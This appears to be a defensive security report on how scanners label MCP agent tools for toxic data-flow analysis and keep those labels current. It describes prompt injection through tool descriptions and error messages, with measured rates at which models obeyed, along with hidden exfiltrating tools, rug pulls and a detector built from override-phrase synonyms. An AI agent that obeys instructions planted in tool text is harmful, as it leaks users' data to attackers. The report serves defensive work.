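Most agents have more than one tool for some roles, which makes it easier to find at least one flow. If *k* tools fill a role and the labeler finds each with probability *r*, its recall for the role, meaning the chance that it finds at least one of them, is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. The number of candidate flows also grows, as the product of the three tool counts.

The five-tool agent has three sinks, so a labeler with these rates would almost certainly find at least one. But the agent has only one source and one private-data tool, so the chance of reporting any true flow is about 0.992 × 0.958, or 95%. Extra tools in one role don't help the labeler find tools in another.

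If the programmer also connects `read_inbox`, which is both a source and a private-data tool, two tools fill each of those roles. The chance that the scanner correctly labels at least one private-data tool rises from 95.8% to 1 − 0.042², or 99.8%. The chance of reporting at least one true flow also rises to about 99.8%. The number of true flows rises from three to 12 (2 sources × 2 private-data tools × 3 sinks).

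Individual errors still have large effects:

- If the labeler misses the private-data label on `read_file`, six of the 12 flows disappear. The scanner still warns about the other six, so the programmer has no sign that anything is missing.
- If the labeler wrongly marks `calculator` as a private-data tool, the report gains 2 × 3 = 6 false flows, for 18 in total.

With four tools in each role, there are 64 true flows. At the Shanghai rates, and with a similar mix of tools, a scanner would report about 101 flows on average, of which about 61 would be true. It would almost always find at least one true flow, but it would miss three or four others and leave the user with about 40 false flows to sort out.

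The formula for *k* tools also assumes that the labeler misses each tool independently. The labeler could easily miss two tools together if they come from the same server and the same developer wrote equally terse descriptions for both, and the second tool would then add little protection.

### Where to set the cut-off

Many labelers produce a score, and the scanner assigns the label when the score reaches a cut-off, such as 600 out of 1,000 in Snyk's enterprise product. A lower cut-off produces more correct labels but also more false ones. Missing a source removes one flow for every pair of a private-data tool and a sink, and a false source adds the same number. A false flow wastes some of the user's time, but a missed one may let an attacker steal their data.

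Yan's study gives a rough idea of how often labeling errors lead to missed or unnecessary blocks. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, sorted tools by what they can do, such as sending, deleting or spending, and gave a confidence score with each answer. Yan then simulated a rule that blocked one category at a time. Because of the model's errors, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent answers with confidence below 0.6 to the user for review, the misses fell to 11% and the unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

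These categories aren't the three roles, but the rates can illustrate the effect on flows. Imagine an agent with 20 tools, two of which truly fill each role, so that there are eight true flows. If the same rates applied to every role and the errors were independent, the average report would look like this:

| | Doubtful labels dropped | Doubtful labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| True labels missed | 14% | 11% |
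| Other tools wrongly labeled | 4% | 7% |
| True flows reported, out of 8 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| False flows reported | 9.4 | 22.5 |

Keeping the doubtful labels adds half a true flow and 13 false ones. A small rise in the rate of wrong labels adds so many false flows because 18 of the 20 tools don't have the role in question, and because the errors multiply across three roles.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) reports the same effect on real code. A language model labeled functions in five agent applications as reading from external or internal sources, and could leave a function unresolved if there was too little evidence. In SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, it left 17% of 435 functions unresolved. It missed none of the functions that needed the external label and wrongly gave that label to only 3.1% of the others. But these figures imply that only about 10 of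 the 21 external labels were right, because so few functions needed the label.

A cut-off also misses confident mistakes. Only three of Yan's 120 tools scored below 0.6, and some tools whose labels changed between runs scored above 0.6. A scanner might do better if it adjusted the cut-off to the agent's other tools. If an agent already has five labeled sources, a doubtful sixth changes little. If it has private-data tools and sinks but no labeled source, whether the user gets any warning depends on the doubtful source, so the scanner should probably show it.

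### How far labelers agree

If careful people disagree about a label, a model's "error" may only be a different reading. The formula for kappa, the statistic that Zhao and colleagues reported for their reviewers, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

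Yan's three annotators agreed strongly on how to label 120 tools. Kappa was 0.89 both for the sensitivity of the data a tool handles, which is close to the private-data role, and for whether its actions affect anyone besides the user, which is close to the public sink role. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was 0.88 for the type of action. Yan chose the tools from a collection of 538 to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, so the agreement isn't due to easy examples. However, the annotators had a written codebook, and none of their labels covered untrusted sources.

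The reviewers in the Shanghai census reached a kappa of only 0.72, but they weren't necessarily less careful. Kappa falls when nearly all items belong in one class. If two people each label 90% of tools as not sinks, they would agree on 82% of tools by chance, so actual agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. *PrivDev* (2026) reports a similar effect among people who checked how a code scanner's data types matched a standard vocabulary for personal data. They agreed on 72.1% of the items, yet alpha was 0.251, while another statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided classes was 0.877. Since most tools lack any given role, a single agreement figure for role labels is hard to interpret without the share of tools in each class.

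SEAgent had OpenAI's o1 and human annotators separately label 80 tools from a benchmark. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.92 for whether a tool's output could contain malicious text, which is close to the source role, 0.87 for whether it contained personal data, and 0.77 for how much harm the tool could do. For example, people gave a tool that opens web addresses a moderate harm rating, while o1 gave it a low one. Separate labeling is a better design than showing people the model's answer first, but the annotators had a specification of each tool's output, which many MCP tools lack.

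Agreement was lower in Yan's test on 100 tools that hadn't been used to tune the model's instructions. The model matched the human labelers' main action label on 90% of tools, but matched their full set of action labels on only 69%. The 69% figure matters more for flows, because a flow can depend on a tool's secondary label, such as the sink label for `fetch_url`. Across all 120 tools, the model matched the full set on 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching.

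Models also disagree with each other. In the Arizona study, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flagged different numbers of tools, and the difference means they disagreed on at least 21 of the 177. Averages can hide such disagreement. On the 125 tools where Zhang and colleagues could compare all three models, GPT-5.4 matched the human ratings 83.8% of the time, DeepSeek 82.2% and Qwen3.8-27B 74.8%. On the separate question of whether anything filters the text, agreement with people ranged from 52.1% for Qwen to 92.9% for DeepSeek.

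Of these researchers, only Yan measured whether a model gives a tool the same labels each time. The model labeled 10 clear tools and 10 difficult ones ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time. Among the difficult tools, the action label changed at least once for five, the data sensitivity label for four, and the label for affecting others for five. Yan picked the tools to contrast easy and hard cases, so these results don't show how often labels change for tools in general.

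An unstable label makes flows appear and disappear between scans. If the labeler marks a tool as a source in seven runs out of ten, two scans of the unchanged tool will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). When the two scans disagree and that tool is the agent's only source, one scan reports every flow and the other reports none. Storing the label after the first run, as Yan's software does, makes the reports consistent, but it keeps whichever label came up first.

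## Descriptions that misstate what a tool does

Most of the label errors counted so far occurred on tools whose developers at least meant to describe them truthfully. A labeler that reads only tool definitions has further trouble when a description leaves out a capability through carelessness, conceals one on purpose, or contains text meant to influence the model that reads it. Suppose the programmer with the five tools connects three more, the last two written by an attacker:

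| Tool | Description | What a reader of the description doesn't learn | Labels from the description | Labels that fit the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `convert_document` | Converts a document to Markdown | It accepts web addresses as well as file paths | private data | source, private data, public sink |
| `convert_units` | Converts miles to kilometers and so on | It reads the user's files and sends them to the developer | none | source, private data, public sink |
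| `get_weather` | Returns a forecast, with added instructions for the model | Nothing about its function | none, unless the instructions sway the labeler | source |

Careless omissions in a tool's description mostly cause scanners to miss source and sink labels the tool should have. Developers describe the job a tool does and often don't mention that it contacts the network to do it. They also forget to mention restrictions, which leads scanners to add labels the tool shouldn't have. In the Arizona study, many of the false alarms came from tools that returned only identifiers or counts, although their definitions suggested they returned more.

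**Deliberate concealment** mostly causes the scanner to miss the private-data and sink labels. Correct labels would help less than usual, because toxic flow analysis looks for harm that an agent can be tricked into doing with legitimate tools, while `convert_units` leaks files by itself whenever the agent calls it. If the scanner labeled it correctly but found no untrusted source among the agent's tools, it would report no flow. The user needs to remove this tool, whatever its labels.

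A tool's description may include **text aimed at a model**. The agent's model may follow instructions in that text even when the tool's output is harmless. If the text only praises the tool, the model may choose the tool more often, but this doesn't change any label. A labeler that is a language model also reads the text, so any label could change. If the labeler puts all of a server's tools in one prompt, as the Shanghai census does, the text could also affect the labels of the server's other tools.

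The last two tools are sources because the attacker wrote the programs and so controls what they return.

### How far descriptions and code disagree

Thin descriptions are common even on popular servers. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 tools from 12 servers drawn at random from a well-known public list. Seven tools had no description of their arguments, 19 had only minimal descriptions, and 16 had complete ones. The researchers judged the descriptions by how well they would help a model use the tool, so even a complete description could omit who can read what the tool sends.

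One of the tools writes formulas into a spreadsheet. Its code rejects certain risky formulas, including those that link to outside addresses, but its description doesn't mention this. When Ye and colleagues gave an agent a task that needed such a formula, the agent called the tool, got an error, and then wrote the same formula with a general data-writing tool that lacks this check. A labeler reading the description also couldn't tell that the first tool is safer.

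Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, compared what servers declare with what they do. They labeled the capabilities of each server's tools from names, descriptions and schemas, then ran the servers and watched for attempts to contact the network. The comparison covers 33 code repositories:

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tool labeled as contacting outside services | 5 | 14 |
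| No tool with such a label | 4 | 10 |

Four of the nine repositories with network activity had no tool whose definition suggested it. Nine is too few for a reliable rate, and Tan and colleagues note that their labeler could have missed a capability that a definition did describe. Not every connection is a public sink, either. In one of the four repositories, a desktop-configuration tool tried to reach an outside host that supports a browser. The definition understated what the tool does, but an attacker probably couldn't have collected anything from that host.

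The code can also give a tool powers that its developer never intended. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a server that offers a text editor for viewing and changing files. When the agent asks to view a folder, the editor puts the folder's path into a shell command, so an attacker who can influence the path can run other commands. The editor's description supports a private-data label, but under attack the tool can do anything a shell can, so it can fill all three roles. An honest developer wouldn't list these powers in the description, because they come from a bug.

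### Text written to influence a model

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, searched public servers for descriptions with suspicious wording. Their program, MCPInspect, checks descriptions against two lists and flags any matches. To build the first list, they split a phrase that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions into verb, adjective and noun, listed synonyms for each, and recombined them. The second list contains tags that draw a model's attention to a passage.

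The filter flagged 18 servers across four registries in data from the summer of 2025. Li and Gao checked them by hand and found that most were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five had descriptions that told the model to call another tool, apparently without bad intent. One of these descriptions, for an email reader, told the model to call a second tool afterwards to clear the message from the inbox.

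These 18 came from about 31,000 entries. Li and Gao call the entries tools but treat their total as the number of servers when calculating rates. Either way, the share is below 0.1%, which is a poor estimate of how common hostile descriptions are because the filter recognizes only the wording on its lists. Li and Gao report precision for the part of MCPInspect that looks for vulnerable code (37 of 41 servers confirmed) but no recall for the wording filter. The filter would also miss a description that merely exaggerates a tool's quality.

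Li and Gao also tested whether agents obey such text. They installed their own hostile server in four agent applications, with up to three models in each, and ran every attack five times. Across the ten combinations of application and model, models followed the instructions in a tool's description in an average of 75% of runs. The average was 40% for GPT-4o, 85% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Five runs per setting are enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

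These rates can't be applied to labelers. A labeling prompt asks for a classification, and the model usually has no tools to call, so it couldn't follow an instruction to read a file. It could follow an instruction about the classification itself, but Li and Gao didn't test one.

In another of their experiments, a hostile tool's description changed how the model used a legitimate email tool. The agent never called the hostile tool, but it sent an email to an address the user hadn't chosen. A flow report built from labels would list the email tool as a sink but might show no source, because the attacker's text arrived with the list of tools rather than in a tool's output. A scanner could represent this by treating the definitions from an untrusted server as a source.

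The same instructions worked in 88% of runs when the hostile tool returned them in an error message. Error messages aren't part of a tool's definition, so a tool from an untrusted developer can still warrant the untrusted-source label even if its definition is clean.

Ye and colleagues distinguish between descriptions that contain instructions and descriptions that only mislead. Detectors of injected instructions can look for the first kind. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work by Shi and colleagues, in which three defenses against prompt injection all failed to stop descriptions written to make the model choose a tool. To recognize the second kind, a checker has to check the description's claims against the tool's code.

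### Harmful code in tools that do their job

Reading a tool's code doesn't settle what the tool does if the reader misses hostile code. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, built test sets to measure how well existing checkers detect such code. They listed 13 harmful behaviors and used language models to write 100 tools that carry out each one. They also collected 10,573 real tools from three public directories and inserted harmful code into 5,727 of them, leaving the tools' ordinary functions intact. They left the other 4,846 unchanged to measure false alarms.

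In the altered tools the description is accurate as far as it goes, so a labeler that reads definitions would give the altered and original versions the same labels. How much is missing depends on the behavior:

- Reading local files and sending them to an outside address adds the private-data and public sink roles.
- Deleting or encrypting files adds the destructive role.
- Using up the machine's processors, or making the tool respond slowly, matches no role label.

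Hu and colleagues ran several kinds of checker on these sets, including the malware service VirusTotal, general code checkers, and scanners made for agent tools by Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group. They report high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. The combination matters because a high miss rate alone might mean only that the cut-off for raising an alarm was too high, and that lowering it would fix the problem.

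Researchers and their language models wrote the samples, so the test doesn't show how many published tools are hostile. Ye and colleagues looked at known attacks and found that attackers rarely put harmful code in tools and used the descriptions instead. They attribute this to effective malware detection, which their own method relies on. The MalTool results suggest that detection is weaker than they assume. If so, attackers may have used descriptions because they were easier, and could later turn to code.

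### Writing the description from the code

One answer to an unreliable description is to discard it. TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues built, takes a server's source code and a list of its tools, and writes a new description for each tool. It has three stages:

1. **Finding the relevant code.** Several tools often share one codebase, so the system finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows every call from there. A language model then removes the parts this tool can never reach. In one case, a charting function had an optional style setting that the tool never used. Without this step, even a strong model wrongly described the tool as letting users customize the style.
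2. **Writing.** The system strips out comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words from them, because a hostile developer could use any of these to mislead the model. A language model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema.
3. **Testing.** The system turns each claim that can be tested into a task, has an agent carry it out with the tool, and asks a language model whether the log supports the claim. It deletes claims that fail. For the spreadsheet tool, the first draft claimed that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, and the system corrected the description.

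A scanner could give its labeler the new description instead of the developer's. The code for `convert_document` would show that the tool accepts web addresses, so an accurate description should mention that.

In tests by Ye and colleagues, an agent completed 175 of 208 tasks (84.1%) with the original descriptions and between 179 and 187 with the generated ones, depending on which model wrote them (87.7% on average). Half of the tasks came from the generated descriptions, which may have slightly favored those descriptions. The cheapest commercial model cost 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds per tool, so generating descriptions for the 12,230 tools in the Shanghai census would cost about $160.

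They didn't test whether a labeler does better with the new descriptions, and another of their experiments gives some reason for doubt. They made a worse copy of one tool from each server, generated descriptions for both versions, and let an agent choose. When the copy lacked a feature, the agent chose it 18.8% of the time. When it lacked only its security checks, the agent chose it 41.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected by chance. Either the descriptions conveyed missing features much better than missing safeguards, or the agent cared less about safeguards. Role labels often depend on safeguards, such as a check that confines `read_file` to one folder.

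The third stage could also remove information that a labeler needs. The system discards claims it can't test by running the tool, such as internal details, because they matter little for choosing a tool. It could therefore discard a note that the tool reports each request to an outside service.

Ye and colleagues tested TRUSTDESC on seven published examples of hostile descriptions, and none of the planted text appeared in its new versions. In a harder test, a language model repeatedly renamed functions and variables in 12 tools to make them sound better. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the renamed tool over an otherwise identical one between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. The highest figure suggests that names still had some influence in some rounds.

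TRUSTDESC works only with source code in Python or TypeScript, and Ye and colleagues exclude tools whose code is harmful when it runs. They dropped eight of the 20 servers they first drew because the eight were remote or needed paid accounts.

### Tracing data through the code

MCP-BiFlow, a system by Hou and colleagues, traces the paths that data can take through a server's Python, JavaScript or TypeScript source code instead of relying on tool descriptions. It first works out which code each tool runs, which is hard because developers register tools in many ways. Only 54 of 100 Python projects that the researchers inspected, and 30 of 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript, used the most direct method. Without the step that matches tools to code, the system's confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287.

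The system then marks four kinds of points in the code: where the agent's arguments come in, where outside content comes in, where the program does something sensitive, and where it returns a result. It follows data forward from the entry points and backward from the end points, keeps the paths that meet, and drops any that a check makes harmless. It uses fixed rules for most of this work and a language model for unclear cases. The output is a complete path through the code, which a person can verify.

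Hou and colleagues use the paths to find vulnerabilities, but some of them correspond closely to role labels:

| Path in the code | Label it would support |
|---|---|
| Web response to the tool's result | Source |
| Contents of a local file to the tool's result | Private data |
| The agent's argument to an outgoing web request | Public sink |
| The agent's argument to a shell command | Potentially all three, and destructive |

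MCP-BiFlow treats web responses and file contents as the same kind of outside content, so a labeler built on it would have to separate the first two rows itself.

The system found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers. The best of four other code checkers found 11, and the widely used CodeQL found one. Every case was a real vulnerability, so the test measures recall but not precision. All 32 involve data going from the agent into a sensitive operation. Eight also involve returned content, but none involves returned content alone, so the results give little evidence of how well the system would find sources.

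Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 public repositories. It produced 549 groups of findings in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, or 0.6% of the repositories. Of these paths, 111 let an attacker run code, five involved database queries, and two let an attacker choose where the server sends a request. The reviewers applied a strict standard suited to reporting bugs to developers, so the 431 groups they rejected weren't all false positives.

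Some of the rejected findings might still matter for labels. In the first round, the reviewers rejected 53 groups because the destination of a request was fixed or set in the server's configuration. That is a good reason to say there is no vulnerability, but a tool with a fixed destination can still be a public sink, for example if `create_issue` always posts to the same public project. A labeler would need to keep such paths and find out who can read what is sent there.

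The method assumes that the developer is honest. A hostile `convert_units` moves data from the user's files to an outgoing request. This path neither starts from the agent's arguments nor ends in the tool's result, so it falls outside both directions that MCP-BiFlow traces. The analysis also doesn't check descriptions for planted instructions, and it can lose track of tools that a server creates while running.

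### Running the tool in a sandbox

SandScope, a system by Tan and colleagues, observes what a server does when it runs. It must be able to start the server but doesn't necessarily need readable source code. It places unique marker values in the server's environment variables (settings that often hold passwords), in a folder of files, and in the arguments of its tool calls. It then starts the server, requests the tool list, calls some of the tools, and searches the results for the markers. It also logs signs of network activity, including connections the sandbox blocks.

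If a marker planted in a file or an environment variable turns up in a tool's result, the tool can bring local data into the agent's context, which is direct evidence for a private-data label. One real server had a tool that returned a planted environment value unchanged. A marker that came from an argument is much weaker evidence. For example, another server only repeated an invalid value in its error message, which SandScope also counts as a finding.

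In a test on 30 small programs with known behavior, the system found 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms. Both problems it missed were programs designed to contact an attacker's server without any sign of it in their output. For a labeler, these would be missed sinks.

Real servers were harder to run. Of the 100 popular repositories Tan and colleagues chose, they could prepare 91 for running and complete a basic scan of 35. Most of the rest failed to build or start. They then called more tools on the 35, successfully for 33, and found markers in the results of 12. They also compared declared and observed network use in those 33 repositories. Only five of the 19 that declared network use showed any during the run. Seeing no connection during a run is therefore poor evidence against a sink label and shouldn't remove one, though it is reasonable to add a label for someone to check when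 a connection does appear.

SandScope chooses which tools to call based on their names and descriptions, which may be wrong. It prioritizes tools that appear to read or list and avoids those that appear to delete, write or create, since calling them could cause damage. It would therefore skip `create_issue`, and it might never get to `convert_units`, which sounds uninteresting. The Shanghai live test had a similar weakness, because it tried tools only in the roles that GPT-4o had already given them. SandScope also misses behavior that needs a login, realistic data or several steps, and it recognizes a marker only if the result contains it in close to its original form.

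If SandScope did call the hostile `convert_units`, though, its log of blocked connections could expose the leak, whereas the other two methods both rely on the code not being deliberately harmful. This requires a real sandbox. SandScope can isolate programs that run in WebAssembly, a portable format that strictly limits what a program can reach, but it runs ordinary servers directly, and Tan and colleagues advise adding a separate sandbox such as Docker for those.

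### Servers without public code

All three methods need something to read or run, and a remote server may offer neither. Zhang and colleagues counted 3,007 such servers, or 16% of the official registry, but this count is approximate. Some of them may have public code that their registry entry doesn't mention. But when a remote server's entry does link to source code, the operator may run different code, so the share of servers whose running code outsiders can't check could be higher than 16%.

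Access is another limit, as Zhang and colleagues found that 1,210 servers (6.4%) require a secret, such as an access key, before a user can connect. They don't give the overlap between these servers and the 3,007, so the two groups together could make up 16% to 22% of the registry.

When a scanner can't see a remote server's code, it can still reason from the tool definitions, as the Arizona method does, if those definitions are truthful. Zhang and colleagues call a weakness "necessary" if every program that fits the definition has it. By that standard, the source label on `fetch_url` is close to necessary, since almost any program that returns the text of web pages will return text that strangers wrote.

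With an account and permission, a scanner can also call the tools. It can put a marker on a web page and check whether `fetch_url` returns it, which would confirm that the tool is an untrusted source. It can't detect what the operator does with the arguments after receiving them. Planting realistic attack text in a live service could also expose other people's agents to it.

A remote server runs on its operator's machine, so it can't open the user's files by itself. It gets only what the agent sends and whatever is in the accounts the user has connected. But the operator receives every argument, so if the operator isn't trustworthy, any tool that accepts free text is a public sink and any tool that returns text is an untrusted source, regardless of its description.

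Applying this rule to every remote server would produce many warnings. Suppose the `calculator` in the original five-tool agent came from an unknown remote operator and accepted input as free text. The calculator would count as both a source and a sink, and the report would list eight data leak flows instead of three. Whether the five extra flows are false positives depends on whether the operator is honest, which a scanner can't determine by checking the calculator's answers.

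## Keeping labels current when tools change

A label that was right on the day of a scan can be wrong a month later. Four kinds of change can cause this, and each needs its own check:

| What changes | Example | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's definition | `read_file` starts accepting web addresses | Comparing a hash of the definition with a stored one |
| The server's behavior, behind the same definition | An update makes `calculator` send its inputs to an outside address | Fixing the version of the code, or testing the tool again |
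| The deployment | Somebody makes the project that `create_issue` writes to public | Reading the user's settings again |
| The labeler | The scanner switches to a newer language model | Storing the labeler's version with each label |

A change to a tool's definition or to a server's behavior may be an ordinary update or an attack. In a rug pull, a developer gets the user to approve a harmless tool and then makes it harmful. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that asks only for internet access and permission to change the desktop. Weeks later, its provider updates the code without changing the tool's name or version number, and the tool now also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them.

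*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, lists other routes for an attacker, who can swap a tool's description after a security review, redirect the server's address to another machine, or compromise a software library that the server uses. Of these, only swapping the description necessarily changes the tool definition.

### How often public servers change

The official MCP registry keeps no history of tool definitions, because its records don't contain them. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) therefore compared the server descriptions, packages and remote addresses that the records do contain. In an August 2026 snapshot, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed at least one of the three between versions. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having changed "silently", meaning that the description or the remote host changed while the identifiers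 stayed the same. That figure includes harmless rewrites.

Kraishan also found 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name, which he calls the closest observable equivalent of a rug pull. But a company that switches hosting provider would look the same in his data, and he didn't contact any of the servers, so he couldn't tell whether any of the moves was hostile. He says researchers have shown in the lab that rug pulls are feasible.

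Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 120 snapshots of the same registry, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, to measure how fast its records change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed something in their registry record and 3.3% changed the description. The description is a summary of the server in at most 100 characters, not the text of its tools, so the 3.3% figure is weak evidence of how fast tool definitions change.

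Among servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, three quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. In his simulation, rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most still caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by, and about half of all description changes came from servers that had only just joined the registry. He recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically rechecking the whole registry.

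*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compares the tools in servers' initial and latest versions. By the latest version, 32.5% of the original tools had changed and 22.1% had disappeared. These shares depend on how long each server had been publishing releases, so they don't give a monthly rate. But they suggest that on an older server, fewer than half of the original labels may still apply to an unchanged definition.

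*SchemaCaps* (2026), a pilot study of input schemas, comes closest to showing a tool's role change. It looks for updates that widen what a tool may do while keeping every old call valid, so no failure prompts anyone to review the tool. It found such changes in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, all from six servers. The sample consisted of official reference servers and heavily downloaded packages, and the study doesn't give a rate for MCP servers in general.

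### Tool pinning

Tool pinning detects a changed definition by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different one. mcp-scan has had pinning since its launch. The user sees it work as follows:

1. During the first scan, the scanner fetches the tools and computes a hash for each. Invariant Labs says that it uses the hashes to detect changes to tool descriptions, without listing exactly which fields it hashes.
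2. The scanner saves its state on the user's machine. Snyk gives `~/.mcp-scan` as the default location for scan results and scanner state, which presumably include the hashes.
3. During a later scan, it fetches the tools again and compares the new hashes with the saved ones.
4. If a hash differs, the user sees warning W003, "Entity has changed". Invariant Labs explains that the description has changed and that this could be a rug pull.

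Pinning can't show that the first version was trustworthy, since the first hash records whatever the server published. It also detects changes only when somebody runs a scan. If a server changes a tool on Monday and the user scans on Friday, the agent may have used the new version all week.

Which fields a scanner hashes also matters. Another scanner, whose code is in Docs.rs' *hunt-scan 0.2.5*, hashes every tool's complete definition, including the input schema. According to a comment in the code, this is to catch changes in capability beyond the name and description. The scanner standardizes and sorts the definitions first, so listing the same tools in a different order doesn't trigger a warning. It then combines them into one hash for the whole server, which can show that some tool changed but not which one.

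### One definition, edited three ways

Suppose the programmer's `read_file` starts out with this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Read a file and return its text.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

Its only role is private data. The table shows three possible edits, each made to the original:

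| Edit | Hash of the description | Hash of the whole definition | Correct roles after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description becomes "Return the text of a file." | changes | changes | private data |
| The description becomes "Read a file or web page and return its text." | changes | changes | source, private data, public sink |
| The schema gains an optional `upload_to` field for a web address | same | changes | private data, public sink |

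Both edits would produce the same W003 warning, although the first is harmless and the second gives the tool two new roles. In the five-tool agent, the second edit raises the number of data leak flows from three to eight (two sources, one private-data tool and four sinks). Comparing the two hashes doesn't show how much the text changed, because a one-word edit changes a hash as thoroughly as a complete rewrite. To find out what changed, the scanner has to keep the old text as well as its hash.

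The `upload_to` edit is the kind of update that *SchemaCaps* looks for, since old calls to `read_file` still work. A scanner that hashed only descriptions would miss the edit, so its report would omit the new flow out through `read_file`.

### Change notices

A server can also announce that its tools have changed, using an MCP message called `notifications/tools/list_changed`. Model Context Protocol (2026) revised the mechanism in its specification of 28 July. It now works like this:

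1. The server declares that it sends such notices.
2. The application opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks for notices about tools. As Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) explains, the server must not send any type of notice that the application hasn't requested.
3. The server confirms which of the requested types it will send.
4. When the tools change, the server sends the notice, which doesn't include the new definitions.
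5. The application treats its stored copy of the tool list as out of date and fetches the list again when it next needs it.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), every tool list now comes with a freshness time, such as five minutes, during which the application can reuse its stored copy. A notice overrides that time. The application should then mark the list out of date and fetch it again, but neither step is mandatory. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, the official Python library deletes the stored list when a notice arrives. None of these rules covers warning the user, asking for a new approval or relabeling anything.

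If the server sends no notice, the application depends on the freshness time, but the server may change its tools before that time runs out. An application may also keep using an old list if it can't reach the server to get a new one. If the connection to a local server drops, the application has to subscribe again, and it should fetch the list then in case it missed a notice.

When a notice arrives, a labeler can check the hashes immediately instead of waiting for the next scan. But notices come from the server, and a developer carrying out a rug pull has good reason not to send one. A scanner that disconnects after each scan won't receive notices, and some applications may not act on them. In a thread on Cursor's forum, users complain that the editor ignores the notice during a session, so tools that a server adds after the user logs in don't appear.

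Model Context Protocol lets a server return different tools depending on the user's credentials. A scanner that connects without credentials may see and label only a `login` tool. A scanner that uses different credentials from one scan to the next may report that the tools changed when only the credentials did.

### Changes that leave the definition alone

A hash of a tool's definition can't show that the code behind the tool has changed. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of description quality, notes that its method couldn't capture descriptions that go stale after a code update, and suggests a study over time.

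Repeating the same calls and comparing the results can reveal such changes. *ProbeID* (2026) did this over 77 days and found seven tools whose outputs drifted while the pinned version showed no change. For one of them, a recommendation tool for Amazon's cloud services, the drift score rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days. In a simulated rug pull, checking tools this way reduced the share of calls that returned wrong values from 6.3% to 1.7%.

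A change in a tool's output usually doesn't mean its role has changed, though. A tool that reports current weather conditions scored 1.00 throughout, as expected, because the weather changes. To keep labels current, a scanner would need to retest the role itself at intervals, using planted markers and a log of network connections.

Pinning a tool to one version of its code removes the need to detect some changes. Docker (2025) announced commit pinning for its catalog of MCP servers, which ties a listing to one recorded state of the source code. A labeler that has examined this code can keep its labels until someone approves a newer commit. Pinning doesn't work for a remote server, because its operator can change the code at any time. A scanner can at least store the server's address and relabel the tools when the host changes, which would have caught the 370 moves in Kraishan's census if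 the users had been scanning.

*ProbeID* also recorded a change in deployment. On day 69, a change on the researchers' own machine completely altered the output of a tool that lists the folders a file server may open. They reasonably excluded the tool from their counts because the server was the same. But a private-data label depends on which folders the server can open, so a scanner could save that list, along with settings such as whether a project is public, and check them again at each scan.

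### A relabeling procedure

A scanner can combine these checks so that users don't have to review every edit:

1. Put each tool's definition into a standard form and hash all of it, including the schemas and annotations.
2. Look for a stored label with the same server, tool name, definition hash and labeler version. If there is one, and the recorded address and settings still hold, reuse it.
3. Otherwise, store the new text and run the labeler on it.
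4. Compare the new roles with those in the last version that a person approved.
5. If the tool has gained a role, show a person the old and new text and ask. If not, save the result without interrupting anyone.

The scanner would ask the programmer one question each about two of the three edits to `read_file`, the web pages and `upload_to`, and none about the harmless rewording. Step 4 compares the new version with the last approved one because *MCP-38* warns of gradual changes, each too small to raise an alarm. If the scanner compared each version only with the one before, it could ask about a new role once, get no answer, and then treat the role as normal.

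The labeler's randomness can lead to needless questions. Even a harmless rewording causes a fresh run, and Yan found that a model's labels for difficult tools can change between runs on the same text. Running the current labeler several times on both the old and the new text, and asking about an added role only if it appears consistently, would prevent some of these questions.

If a developer deletes the mention of web addresses from the description of `fetch_url`, the labeler may drop the tool's roles, which also removes all three flows. The scanner can keep the old roles until the code or a test supports removing them, but it will then report some false flows when a tool really has become more limited.

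The scanner must also check every changed definition for hostile wording, even if no role changes. A rug pull can add hidden instructions to the description of `send_email` while the tool remains a public sink. Step 5 alone would let that edit through without alerting the user.

Updating the labeler makes every stored label out of date at once, so it needs separate treatment. As the Arizona reruns showed, a new model can add source labels to tools that haven't changed, and asking every user about each of those would be confusing. It would be better for the scanner's operator to run both labelers on a sample of tools, review the differences, and release the new labels with a note that the scanner has changed.

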